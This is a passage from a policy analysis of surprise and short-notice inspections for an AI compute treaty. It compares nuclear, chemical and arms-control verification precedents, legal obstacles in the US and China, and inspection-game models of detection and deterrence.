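| Provision | Notice | Places open | How far inside | Can the state refuse? |
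|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA unannounced routine inspection | None | Declared facilities with more than a small amount of nuclear material | Agreed "strategic points" and accounting records | No, though unusual circumstances can justify limits |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or two hours or less during another visit to the same site | Nuclear sites, other declared places, and any location for environmental sampling | Looking, sampling and measuring, with restrictions to protect secrets | Not on nuclear sites; at some other places it can offer "other means" |
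| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Any place, declared or not | Negotiated on the spot | Not outright, but it can limit access and offer alternatives |
| New START inspection | 32 hours before the team reaches the country | Declared bases and facilities | Counting warheads on a chosen missile, or checking items not deployed | No, within a yearly limit of 18 visits |
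| Iran deal, suspicious sites | Up to 24 days | Undeclared places that worried the IAEA | Access, or another agreed way to settle the concern | At first, but five of eight members could overrule it |
| UN mandate for Iraq, 2002 | None | Any place, including presidential sites | Buildings, records, vehicles and underground areas | No |

Only the Iraq mandate comes close to giving inspectors access anywhere at any time. In resolution 1441, the Security Council demanded "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" and let inspectors freeze a site by stopping all movement around it. Iraq had lost a war in 1991 and was facing another, so its consent meant little. South Africa voluntarily offered similar access in 1993, "within reason", to show that it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. A state trying to prove that it has disarmed wants inspectors to look everywhere, but a state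 with a secret data centre or a valuable lawful one does not.

The other rows are more useful precedents for the United States and China, because states accepted those terms through negotiation. The terms also limit inspectors. Under the model agreement, the IAEA may request a "special inspection" to visit a place or see information beyond its routine rights, but it must first consult the state and normally obtain its consent. Under the protocol, the agency may not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it must usually give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before asking for access.

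### From notice to entry

A treaty's notice period says little about when inspectors will get inside. The longest delays often come after they have landed.

The verification annex published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team arrives at the border or airport. The state then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, and the two sides can negotiate for another 72 hours if they disagree about where that edge runs. The annex requires the state to let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival, the sum of these two periods, so entry can come 120 hours, or five days, after the notice. At most declared facilities, the state has only 24 hours to deliver the team and a briefing may last no more than three hours, so the total time from notice to entry falls to 39 hours.

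The annex's rules on site exits are meant to stop the state from using this time to remove evidence. The state must record all vehicles leaving the site, but it can wait until 12 hours after the team lands, so with the minimum notice it doesn't have to record anything for the first day. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can film the exits and inspect departing vehicles under agreed restrictions, but they may not search people or private passenger cars. That exemption is sensible at a chemical plant, where a person could not carry out a reactor vessel, but an engineer could leave a data centre with a trillion-weight model on a drive in her pocket.

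The Iran deal allowed much longer, up to 24 days. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or an alternative, the deal's eight members had seven more days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* notes that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision unless at least one Western member joined them, and that the procedure was due to last 15 years. If an AI agreement copied the 24-day limit, an operator who began the example hall's 23-day training run on the day of the request could finish it before inspectors got in.

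Even the IAEA's shorter notice periods can be longer in practice, because complementary access takes place only in "regular working hours" unless the state agrees otherwise. If the agency gave 24 hours' notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday, inspectors might have to wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours later. Data halls run all weekend, so an AI agreement would need to drop this rule.

The state gets no notice of an unannounced routine inspection, but it may still know roughly when to expect one. Under the model agreement, the IAEA should, where practicable, tell the state in advance the general periods in which it plans announced and unannounced visits. The agency must also take account of the operator's work schedule. National law may also allow a delay after the inspectors arrive. Switzerland gives its operators up to two hours, according to Droit-bilingue's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021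 (SaO)* (2021).

If an inspector needed a new visa for every visit, each application would reveal that a visit was planned. The IAEA protocol therefore requires the state to issue visas within a month of a request and to make them valid for at least a year and for repeated entries. A fact sheet by the NNSA (2020), the US nuclear security agency, includes this among a state's main duties. An inspector with such a visa can choose her own day of travel, but an airline will usually send her name to the destination's border authorities before she lands. If her flight takes ten hours and the drive to the site takes two, the government has half a day in which it could warn the operator.

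Escorts could also delay an inspection. Both IAEA agreements let the state send its own officials with the inspectors, provided this does not hold them up. An AI agreement could make the rule stricter by letting inspectors start without an escort who fails to appear.

Under New START, which expired in February 2026, the inspecting side gave 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but named the base only after the team had landed. The host then had an hour to stop the movement of any missiles or bombers subject to inspection. Each side could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other facilities, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024).

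This method would suit declared data centres well. A state with 40 halls would know that inspectors were coming but not which hall they would visit, so it would have to clean up every hall where it was breaking the rules. The method would work less well for a suspected secret site, because a state with only one would know where to send the warning.

### The draft treaty's 24 hours and 20 visits

Article X of the treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires a state to grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the International Superintelligence Agency calling for a challenge inspection. That is a fifth of the longest wait allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the draft includes no long negotiation over the perimeter.

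The article has no rules on visas, entry points or transport. If the inspectors are on another continent when the 24 hours begin, the state could grant access on time but before they arrive. The drafters could fix this by adopting the IAEA's year-long visas and keeping a team in each major region.

During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave it. This closes the gap in the chemical weapons rules for items carried out in pockets and private cars. However, the officials may come from the agency or from any state that has signed the treaty. The wording does not exclude the inspected state, so its police could be the ones searching its engineers. The draft should require at least one foreign official at each exit, which again means having people nearby before the inspection starts.

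Exit checks also do not stop data from leaving by cable. At ten gigabits a second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building takes about 13 minutes. Cutting the connection would stop the transfer but could interrupt services for thousands of customers unconnected to the suspicion.

Twenty-four hours matters more at a small site than at a large one. Nobody could move 100,000 chips out of a hall in a day without attracting attention, but two people could load 16 H100-class chips into a van in an hour. Sixteen such chips fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. The related agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any larger group of them outside monitored facilities.

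The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each party's territory. This limit stops a rival from disrupting a state's data centres with repeated accusations, but it also makes random searches unlikely to find a small cluster. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a state had 1,000 buildings that could hide a forbidden cluster and one of them did. Twenty random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. If intelligence reports or a whistleblower narrowed the list to 40 buildings, the chance would rise to 50%.

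The chemical weapons treaty sets no cap on visits, and the draft's cap of 20 seems reasonable if visits follow good leads. But the draft lets a majority of the agency's Executive Council change the cap. A state that joined because of it could find it doubled during a dispute, when the state would need the protection most. Requiring a larger majority, or delaying any increase until the next year, would make the cap more credible.

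### How ready surprise visits are

Ansari's April 2026 review put physical inspection in its highest readiness category, "currently deployable". The rating covers periodic and surprise visits to data centres, chip factories and storage sites. Ansari identifies labour as the main drawback, since inspectors cannot be everywhere or watch continuously.

If there were 500 declared halls, inspecting each one twice a year would take roughly 300 inspectors. This assumes that each visit takes six inspectors five days, for a total of 30,000 inspector-days a year, and that each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field. States could afford this many inspectors, but finding enough chip experts would be harder.

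The rating looks more optimistic than *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies and, as Ansari reports, judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system with some non-public information. The second level takes months and adds interviews, samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. At the third, auditors work with the company for years and may examine any area of concern. The highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring meant to expose deliberate deception.

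The two judgements are compatible because they concern different tasks. Inspectors could now enter a data centre and count its servers, but they could not yet be confident of catching a government that had spent a year preparing to deceive them.

Inspectors would also need an official inventory to compare with what they found. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. The equivalent of a nuclear plant's itemised material list would be a confidential report of all the chips, servers and network equipment in a data centre. Krawec rated its present feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. Short-notice inspection therefore depends more on creating a body with that power than on inventing new equipment.

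### Warrants and private data centres

A treaty binds the state that joins it, but many AI data centres belong to companies. The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would therefore almost certainly apply to inspections the government arranged under an AI agreement.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm who had turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. But the Court made inspection warrants fairly easy to obtain. The judge does not need evidence of a violation if the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, and the agency can apply without telling the owner. Choosing data halls by lottery would probably qualify as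 a neutral plan, so routine visits could still be unannounced even if they required a warrant.

Some trades have weaker Fourth Amendment protection because the government regulates them closely. Congress might try to add AI data centres to this group, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running junkyards. It refused to add hotels. If a treaty imposed strict chip licensing, the case for adding data centres would be stronger than the case for hotels was, but the Court might still reject it.

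The 1998 act that carries out the chemical weapons treaty in the United States turns these principles into a procedure. The government first asks for consent from the owner, who may refuse for any reason or none. It can then ask a magistrate judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. For a routine inspection, an administrative warrant is enough, and the government mainly has to explain why the inspectorate selected the plant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a precise description of the place.

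This is a problem for challenge inspections, because the evidence may come from a foreign intelligence service that does not want an American judge to see it. The convention provides for a refusal by allowing a state to take account of its constitutional rules on searches. In return, the state must provide as much access as it can, make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way, and not use its constitution to hide a violation. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need a similar clause, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask what they would get if a judge refused.

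The act's rules on notice would also need to change. For routine visits, *22 USC 6724* requires the government to notify the owner and operator within six hours of hearing from the inspectorate, or as soon as possible afterwards. For challenge visits, the government may notify them at any appropriate time. The challenge-visit rule would suit unannounced AI inspections better, because it lets officials wait until the team is at the gate.

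American rules for the IAEA's complementary access give the operator even more help. The agency notifies the US government at least 24 hours ahead, and the Commerce Department then informs the owner as soon as possible, according to LegalFix's *Section 784.4*. If the owner asks, the government can send an advance team to help identify sensitive technology before the inspectors arrive. The implementing law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows access only after the government issues a written notice, which it may post at the site if it cannot deliver it. US officials stay with the IAEA team throughout, and the government seeks an administrative warrant if the owner refuses entry, according to the regulations on Lexaris. These steps protect secrets well, but they would give a cheating operator a day to prepare.

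Other countries have made warrants quicker to obtain. Australia's chemical weapons act, in the version published by the Australian Government (2014), lets officials get them by telephone, so they need not travel to a court while inspectors wait.

The agreement could also secure the operator's consent before any visit. In the example hall, each chip needs a new boot licence every three months, and the operator could accept unannounced visits as a condition of receiving one. The operator could still lock the gate and insist on a warrant, but the approvers could then decline to renew its licences. The condition would need careful drafting, because American courts limit the government's power to make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a permit. It would not help inspectors enter a private house containing a secret cluster, because the owner would never have applied for a licence.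 Homes also receive the strongest protection under the Fourth Amendment.

### Data and secrecy law in China

In China, the state's control over information is probably a greater obstacle than an owner's refusal. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as such a body, and operators would want to know before handing over logs.

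The Counter-Espionage Law adds a personal risk for staff. Since its revision in 2023, it has covered the illegal supply of documents, data and other materials related to national security. A technician who answered an inspector's questions about unusual jobs could fear prosecution, even though the inspector had immunity.

China already lets OPCW teams visit its chemical plants and the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear facilities. But if Chinese officials had to approve each data transfer separately, they could admit a team on time and then delay giving it the logs. An AI agreement should therefore require standing approval for agreed types of data. It could take effect only after both countries had changed their laws, so that neither had to trust the other to do so later.

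### Inspectors who live on site

Resident inspectors avoid most of these delays because they are already at the gate. They need no flight or arrival notice, and one visa covers a long stay. START combined 12 types of inspection visit with continuous monitoring by resident teams, according to an article-by-article analysis on the FAS website.

American monitors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, until START expired in December 2009. They watched its exits and examined vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Because they were already there, they did not have to announce their arrival, but most of the factory was closed to them.

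New START dropped this arrangement and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Notices cost much less than a foreign team living at the factory, but they helped only if Russia sent them and the United States could check them by other means.

Watching the exits would be harder at a data centre, because a chip fits in a bag. The monitors would have to search staff as well as lorries, or use seals and cameras to account for the chips inside. Scher and colleagues see such continuing access as a first stage, until tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips reduce the need for inspections.

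Resident teams also need far more people. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five, since a week has 168 hours. Keeping two on duty at each of 500 halls would take about 5,000, compared with the 300 estimated above for twice-yearly visits. Inspectors who live beside a hall for years also have more time to learn its secrets or befriend the staff they are supposed to watch. Resident teams therefore make most sense at the few largest halls, where a forbidden run could finish soonest.

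Inspectors not stationed at a data centre could still live in the country. The IAEA already has regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto. A team with standing visas and an office in the same city could reach a data centre within an hour or two of deciding to go. No passenger list would reveal the visit, though the local police could still follow the team's car.

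## What surprise visits can and cannot detect

The case for surprise visits assumes that inspectors know which building to enter, that they go there often enough, that a violation leaves something they can observe, and that the operator can't remove it before they get in. Surprise helps mainly with the last of these, by leaving the operator less time to remove evidence.

### Knowing where to go

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how well nuclear treaties had detected cheating. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 while the IAEA was regularly inspecting its declared plants. States then strengthened the system, and Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version. This is encouraging, but the record cannot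 include violations that are still secret.

Under the stronger rules, the IAEA relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious places. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list similar sources for finding data centres: heat that infrared satellites can detect, electricity use, customs records of chip imports, large payments, and whistleblowers. They expect these sources to reveal large facilities more reliably than small or disguised ones. A surprise visit is a good way to follow up such a lead, but a poor way to search a country for a building nobody has reported.

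### What four violations leave behind

Suppose the inspectors have the right building. What they can find there depends on what the operator did.

| Violation | What inspectors could find | How long the evidence lasts | Value of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a rack of chips elsewhere | Empty slots, broken seals, missing serial numbers | Until the rack returns | High for a few racks, lower for thousands of chips |
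| Changing the boot image, or start-up firmware | A hash that does not match the approved version | Until the operator restores the approved file and restarts the chip | High |
| Completing a forbidden training run | Logs, power records, perhaps a copy of the model | As long as the records survive | Low |
| Copying a boot key | Usually nothing in the hall | No evidence to preserve | Almost none |

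Surprise is most useful against changes that an operator can quickly reverse. Restoring a boot image and restarting a server may take only minutes, so a few hours' notice could give the operator enough time to hide the change. Returning thousands of chips to their racks would take much longer, so inspectors could probably detect missing chips even if they gave a day's notice.

A finished training run leaves the chips as they were. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs. Arriving without notice does not help if the logs are sound, since inspectors could read them just as easily a month later, or if they were false from the start.

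Copying a boot key doesn't change the original, and the copy may be in another country, so even daily visits to the data hall would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to check the devices that held the key instead.

### How often inspectors would have to come

Suppose an agreement covers 200 declared sites, which is an assumption, and allows 20 random visits a year. Each site then receives an average of r = 0.1 visits a year. The chance of a visit to one site on a given day is r/365, so the chance of T days without a visit is (1 − r/365)^T, which is very close to exp(−rT/365). The chance that at least one visit falls within a run of T days is therefore

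1 − exp(−rT/365).

For a 90-day run at one site, this chance is about 2.4%. If inspectors visited the site monthly on average, still on random dates, the chance would be about 95%.

| Average visits to the site per year | Visit during a 23-day run | Visit during a 90-day run | Visit during a 23-day run or the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 39% | 88% |
| 12 | 53% | 95% | over 99.9% |
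| 52 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column applies if the run leaves evidence that survives for a year. At two visits a year, reliable logs would raise the chance of a useful visit from 12% to 88%. But inspectors who read the logs after the run has ended can only report the violation, because the operator already has the model.

These percentages are the chances that inspectors arrive. Detection is less likely, because a visit can miss the evidence. If a visit has a 50% chance of finding it, the 2.4% falls to 1.2%. For monthly visits, the 95% falls to about 77% if each visit has its own independent 50% chance, since a later team may find what an earlier one missed. It falls to about 47% if one disguise fools either every team or none. A government that has prepared one good disguise is closer to this second case.

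Monthly visits to all 200 sites would mean 2,400 visits a year, which would take about 720 inspectors on the staffing assumptions used earlier. An inspectorate could save effort by visiting some sites more than others. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) derives a way to set each location's inspection probability from a judgement of its importance. If the 20 most important sites received 15 of the 20 annual visits, the chance of a visit during a 90-day run at one of them would rise from 2.4% to 17%. At the other 180 sites, it would fall to 0.7%.

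The size of a hall is a good guide to its importance, because a larger hall could finish the forbidden run sooner and leave less time for a visit to catch it. A hall with 100,000 chips could finish in 23 days, while one with 10,000 would need about 230. Two random visits a year would have a 12% chance of catching the run at the large hall and a 72% chance at the small one. The IAEA has a comparable rule for nuclear material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives times ranging from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium.

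Random visits are better than fixed ones at interrupting short runs, but slightly worse at interrupting long ones. If inspectors came on the first of every month, an operator could fit a 23-day run between two visits with no risk. Random visits averaging one a month would have a 53% chance of interrupting that run. The fixed schedule would always interrupt a 90-day run, while the random one would have a 5% chance of missing it. An inspectorate could combine a few scheduled visits, which limit the longest gap, with random ones in between.

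### Inspection games

The formula assumes that the operator picks a date and ignores what the inspectors do, but a real cheat would watch them. Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game, in which each side chooses its best plan knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) explains that such a game differs from an ordinary statistical test because someone may have manipulated the data to hide a violation.

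Dresher (1962) developed an early inspection game at RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector can examine only a fixed number of events from a longer series, such as possible nuclear tests detected by seismographs. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a version in which the operator sees each inspection and knows how many remain. The operator can violate the rules in one period, and an inspection in that period always detects the violation.

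If there is one visit in a 12-month year, and the operator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating successfully, von Stengel's solution gives each month from January to November a 1 in 13 chance of the visit and December a 2 in 13 chance. December's chance is higher because the operator is tempted to wait for an early visit, which would leave it free to cheat for the rest of the year.

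With one visit, the operator's expected profit from cheating is still 11/13, or about 85%, of what it would gain if nobody inspected. Three visits reduce this to 55% and six to 18%. A heavier penalty can reduce it as much as more visits can. With three visits, a penalty nine times the gain reduces it from 55% to 7%.

In the model, any annual quota has a weakness, because a state that has seen the last permitted visit can cheat safely until the new year. The treaty draft discussed earlier allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so a rival that used them all by the end of October would leave two months uncovered. Inspectors should hold some visits back, or negotiators could let unused visits carry over so that inspectors lose nothing by saving them.

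An inspectorate can strengthen deterrence by announcing that it chooses inspection dates at random, provided it keeps the dates themselves secret. Von Stengel found that if the inspector commits publicly to the random schedule, the operator obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspectorate would be tempted to save money by skipping visits to a state that always complied, and the state could then break the rules. An inspectorate could bind itself by drawing the year's dates in January and giving every member a hash of the list combined with a secret random number. In December it would reveal both, and the members could check that it had kept to the draw.

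### When random visits deter

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out how likely detection must be to make cheating a bad bet. Let G be the state's gain from undetected cheating, L its loss if caught, and p the chance of detection. Cheating has an expected value of G(1 − p) − Lp. This is negative, and so worse than obeying the rules, when

p > G / (G + L).

If a state would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from success, detection must be more likely than not to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough. The 2.4% chance from 20 visits over 200 sites would deter a 90-day run only if the loss were about 40 times the gain, even if the visit never missed the evidence. The 95% chance from monthly visits would deter a state whose gain was up to 18 times its loss.

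States may disagree widely about G. If a secret model gave its owner only a few months' advantage, modest inspections might deter it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a large enough lead in AI might give lasting dominance, and the leader would then have little reason to accept monitoring. L is just as uncertain because it depends on what other states do after they discover a violation. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

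Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspectors. If a fare is €3 and the fine €60 (invented figures), checking one passenger in 20 is enough to ensure that fare-dodging saves nothing on average. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests one reason was that regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check any tickets. The few people qualified to inspect AI chips would be at least as easy to recognise at an airport, which could give away a surprise visit.

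Avenhaus also shows how much a cheating operator gains from seeing the inspectors' visit. Suppose inspectors make one visit during the year and a thorough check at the end, and neither ever makes a mistake. If the operator can see the visit and start cheating just afterwards, the inspectors' best plan is to come at mid-year, and cheating can continue for six months. If the operator must choose its starting date without seeing the visit, the inspectors can reduce the expected time to detection to 1/e of a year, or about 134 days, by visiting on a random date.

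Visits seem closer to the first situation, because everyone in a data hall would notice a team of inspectors. Sensors that took readings at secret, random times would be closer to the second. The reduction from 183 days to 134 is useful, but both are far too long to stop a 23-day run.

### What false alarms cost

An honest state may lose business, reveal secrets or face public suspicion after a false alarm, and this makes honesty less attractive. If a false alarm has probability α and costs the state F, Avenhaus's condition becomes

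p > (G + αF) / (G + L).

Suppose L is nine times G, F equals G, and an honest site has a 20% chance of a false alarm. The risk of a false alarm then raises the detection chance needed for deterrence from 10% to 12%. This increase is small, but it would be larger if false alarms were more likely or F were larger.

False alarms also take up an inspectorate's time. If it makes 2,400 visits a year and 1% produce a false alarm, it has to investigate 24 innocent cases. If one of the 200 sites runs a forbidden 90-day job, about three visits to that site will take place during the job. Even if all three detect it, roughly eight out of nine alarms that year will be false. Inspectors who learn to expect innocent explanations may accept one too readily. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but inspectors would also miss more violations.

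Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, studied two unannounced visits a year to a nuclear facility and concluded that planners could ignore false alarms when choosing the dates. They assumed the expected harm from a false alarm was very small compared with the other stakes. That may be reasonable for nuclear plants, where inspectors have decades of experience in resolving discrepancies. AI inspectors would have no such experience at first, and a single public accusation against a leading company could seriously harm it.

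### Blocked doors in Iraq, 1991–1998

UNSCOM and the IAEA had very broad rights in Iraq after the 1991 war, so their experience is a demanding test of what surprise visits can achieve. A United Nations chronology records repeated attempts to keep the inspectors out.

- In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. Inspectors later seized the equipment and oversaw its destruction.
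- In September 1991 IAEA inspectors found a large collection of papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons effort. Iraq confiscated some of them and kept the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the rest.
- In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of the Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. When they got in, the evidence suggested that somebody had removed material during the wait.
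- In March 1996 Iraq delayed entry to five sites for up to 17 hours.
- In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside a site filmed people moving files, burning documents and dumping ash into a river.

According to the Washington Institute, inspectors reported that at one of the sites where Iraq delayed them in March 1996, all the important documents had gone by the time they entered. Paper is easy to carry away or burn, and in these cases surprise worked only when inspectors got in at once. A state that can hold a team at the gate for 17 hours has that long to remove or destroy evidence. But the delay also suggests that it has something to hide, and UNSCOM learned a good deal about Iraq's methods by watching what happened during delays.

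Other evidence came from slower work. Iraq at first claimed that its biological research was only defensive. On 1 July 1995, after UNSCOM's investigators had built a strong case, it admitted to an offensive programme but denied putting any agents into weapons. The following month General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had made biological weapons. It also handed over a large store of documents from a chicken farm, where it said Kamel had hidden them.

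UNSCOM acknowledged in its *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) that Iraq had very substantially misled it during the commission's first four years. It had to revise earlier findings that Iraq was complying, because it had generally based them on Iraq's own declarations. Four years of intrusive inspection had left a large programme partly hidden, and one defection changed the commission's understanding of it within weeks.

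Sampling revealed evidence that Iraq could not easily burn. Inspectors dug up the remains of missile warheads that Iraq said had never held chemical agents, and laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, including VX, on some of them. Inspectors also recovered a dozen shells filled with mustard agent at a former storage site. Iraq had argued that such agents would have decayed long before, but tests in April 1998 found that the mustard was still 94% to 97% pure.

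Movable equipment was harder to find. Before UNSCOM arrived, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. It kept them in shipping containers and moved them among sites around Baghdad until 1996. A missing rack of AI chips would pose the same problem, because inspectors could show that it had left the hall without learning where it went.

Surprise still produced some important finds. In July 1998 an inspection team found a document on Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s. UNSCOM inferred from its figures that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so some of those bombs might still have existed. Iraq took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August and monitoring on 31 October, and the remaining teams left just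 before American and British air strikes in December.

The inspections had still achieved a great deal. A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned weapons programmes was gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Arms Control Association also reports that in February that year the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq still had meaningful amounts of material for nuclear weapons, but said it could not be certain.

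### Open doors in Iraq, 2002–2003

UN inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 with the unrestricted mandate described earlier. By the time they withdrew on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that nobody had inspected before. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February that Iraq had almost always given access promptly. He said he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the teams were going.

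The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads in a depot and old nuclear research papers in a scientist's home. Their most important discovery came from Iraq's own test data, which showed that the Al Samoud 2 missile had flown farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under UN supervision before the inspectors left.

UN inspectors in Iraq found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain believed that Iraq was hiding weapons and invaded in March 2003. American investigators then searched the country for more than a year and found no such stocks either. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991.

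Surprise visits had therefore given an essentially correct picture, and much of the intelligence had been wrong. But an empty building can mean either that there was nothing to find or that inspectors chose the wrong building. Governments that already believed in hidden weapons preferred the second explanation, even after more than 700 inspections in under four months.

### Old uranium in Iran

Speed mattered much less in Iran. In August 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then took an interest in the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, but Iran did not let inspectors take samples there until August 2003. By then Iran had extensively renovated the building, but laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium on the cloths inspectors had used to wipe surfaces. In October Iran admitted that it had tested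 centrifuges there.

In September 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran as a secret nuclear store, after its agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive. Satellite images indicated that Iran had been removing containers from the site. When the IAEA took samples there in February 2019, it still found particles of processed uranium.

The IAEA asked in January 2020 to visit two more places, near Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for seven months, but when inspectors took samples there in August and September, they again found processed uranium. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Turquzabad and a third site, Lavizan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

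Traces of past activity do not always survive clearly. The IAEA asked in early 2012 to visit a building at the Parchin military base where it suspected Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear bomb. It gained access only in September 2015, after Iran had made major changes to the site. Samples taken there contained two particles of processed uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material in the building.

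### What surprise added

In Iran, inspectors learned where to look from intelligence and opposition groups, then found proof by taking samples. They had to visit the sites, but arriving without warning helped little, because uranium dust can survive renovation and years of delay. In Iraq, surprise helped inspectors seize papers before anyone destroyed them, but a defection, sampling and the patient comparison of records exposed more of the biological and chemical programmes than surprise did.

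A count of discoveries probably understates the value of surprise, because it leaves out violations that states abandoned for fear of a visit. The American investigators concluded that unexpectedly intrusive inspections had helped push Iraq to secretly destroy weapons in 1991. Even when inspectors found nothing, Iraq had to keep equipment packed in containers and ready to move, which must have made the equipment harder to use.

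Uranium enrichment leaves dust that inspectors can detect, but a forbidden training run leaves no lasting record in the chips once they are used for other work. An AI agreement would therefore have to create durable evidence through logs, seals and power meters that the operator cannot secretly alter. Surprise visits would protect these instruments by making it risky to switch one off for a week or run different firmware between inspections.

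An AI inspectorate would also need people willing to report a secret site. Wasil and colleagues cite a US programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. One engineer motivated by a reward of that size might help an inspectorate more than hundreds of random visits.

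### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to examine some of the doubtful events. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

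As an invented example, suppose the Soviet Union had 50 doubtful events a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of choosing it, and seven would have a 14% chance. By the deterrence formula, three inspections would be enough only if the loss from being caught were about 16 times the gain from a test, while seven would be enough if it were about six times the gain. Good intelligence about which events to examine would raise the chance of choosing the test and reduce the loss needed to deter it.

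Seismologists could estimate the number of doubtful events, but they could not calculate how much a secret test was worth to Moscow or how severely Washington would respond. Nor could they decide how many chances to spy the Soviet Union should have to tolerate. Daley therefore describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Washington had already come down from the 20 inspections it sought in 1960, partly because seismology had improved and partly because it wanted an agreement.

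AI negotiators would face the same choice over an annual quota. They could agree on every probability in the tables above and still want different numbers of visits. A government that thinks one secret training run could give its rival a permanent lead will be alarmed by even a 5% chance that inspectors miss it, while one that thinks the lead would last six months may worry more about what another dozen visits would reveal.

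## Checking a site without exposing its secrets

Each extra visit gives inspectors another chance to catch a violation, but also to learn things unrelated to the inspection. An inspector who enters a data hall to count chips also sees how the operator cools them, how the cables run and how many racks are empty. Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem for decades, and some of their remedies would work in a data hall.

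### The transparency-security trade-off

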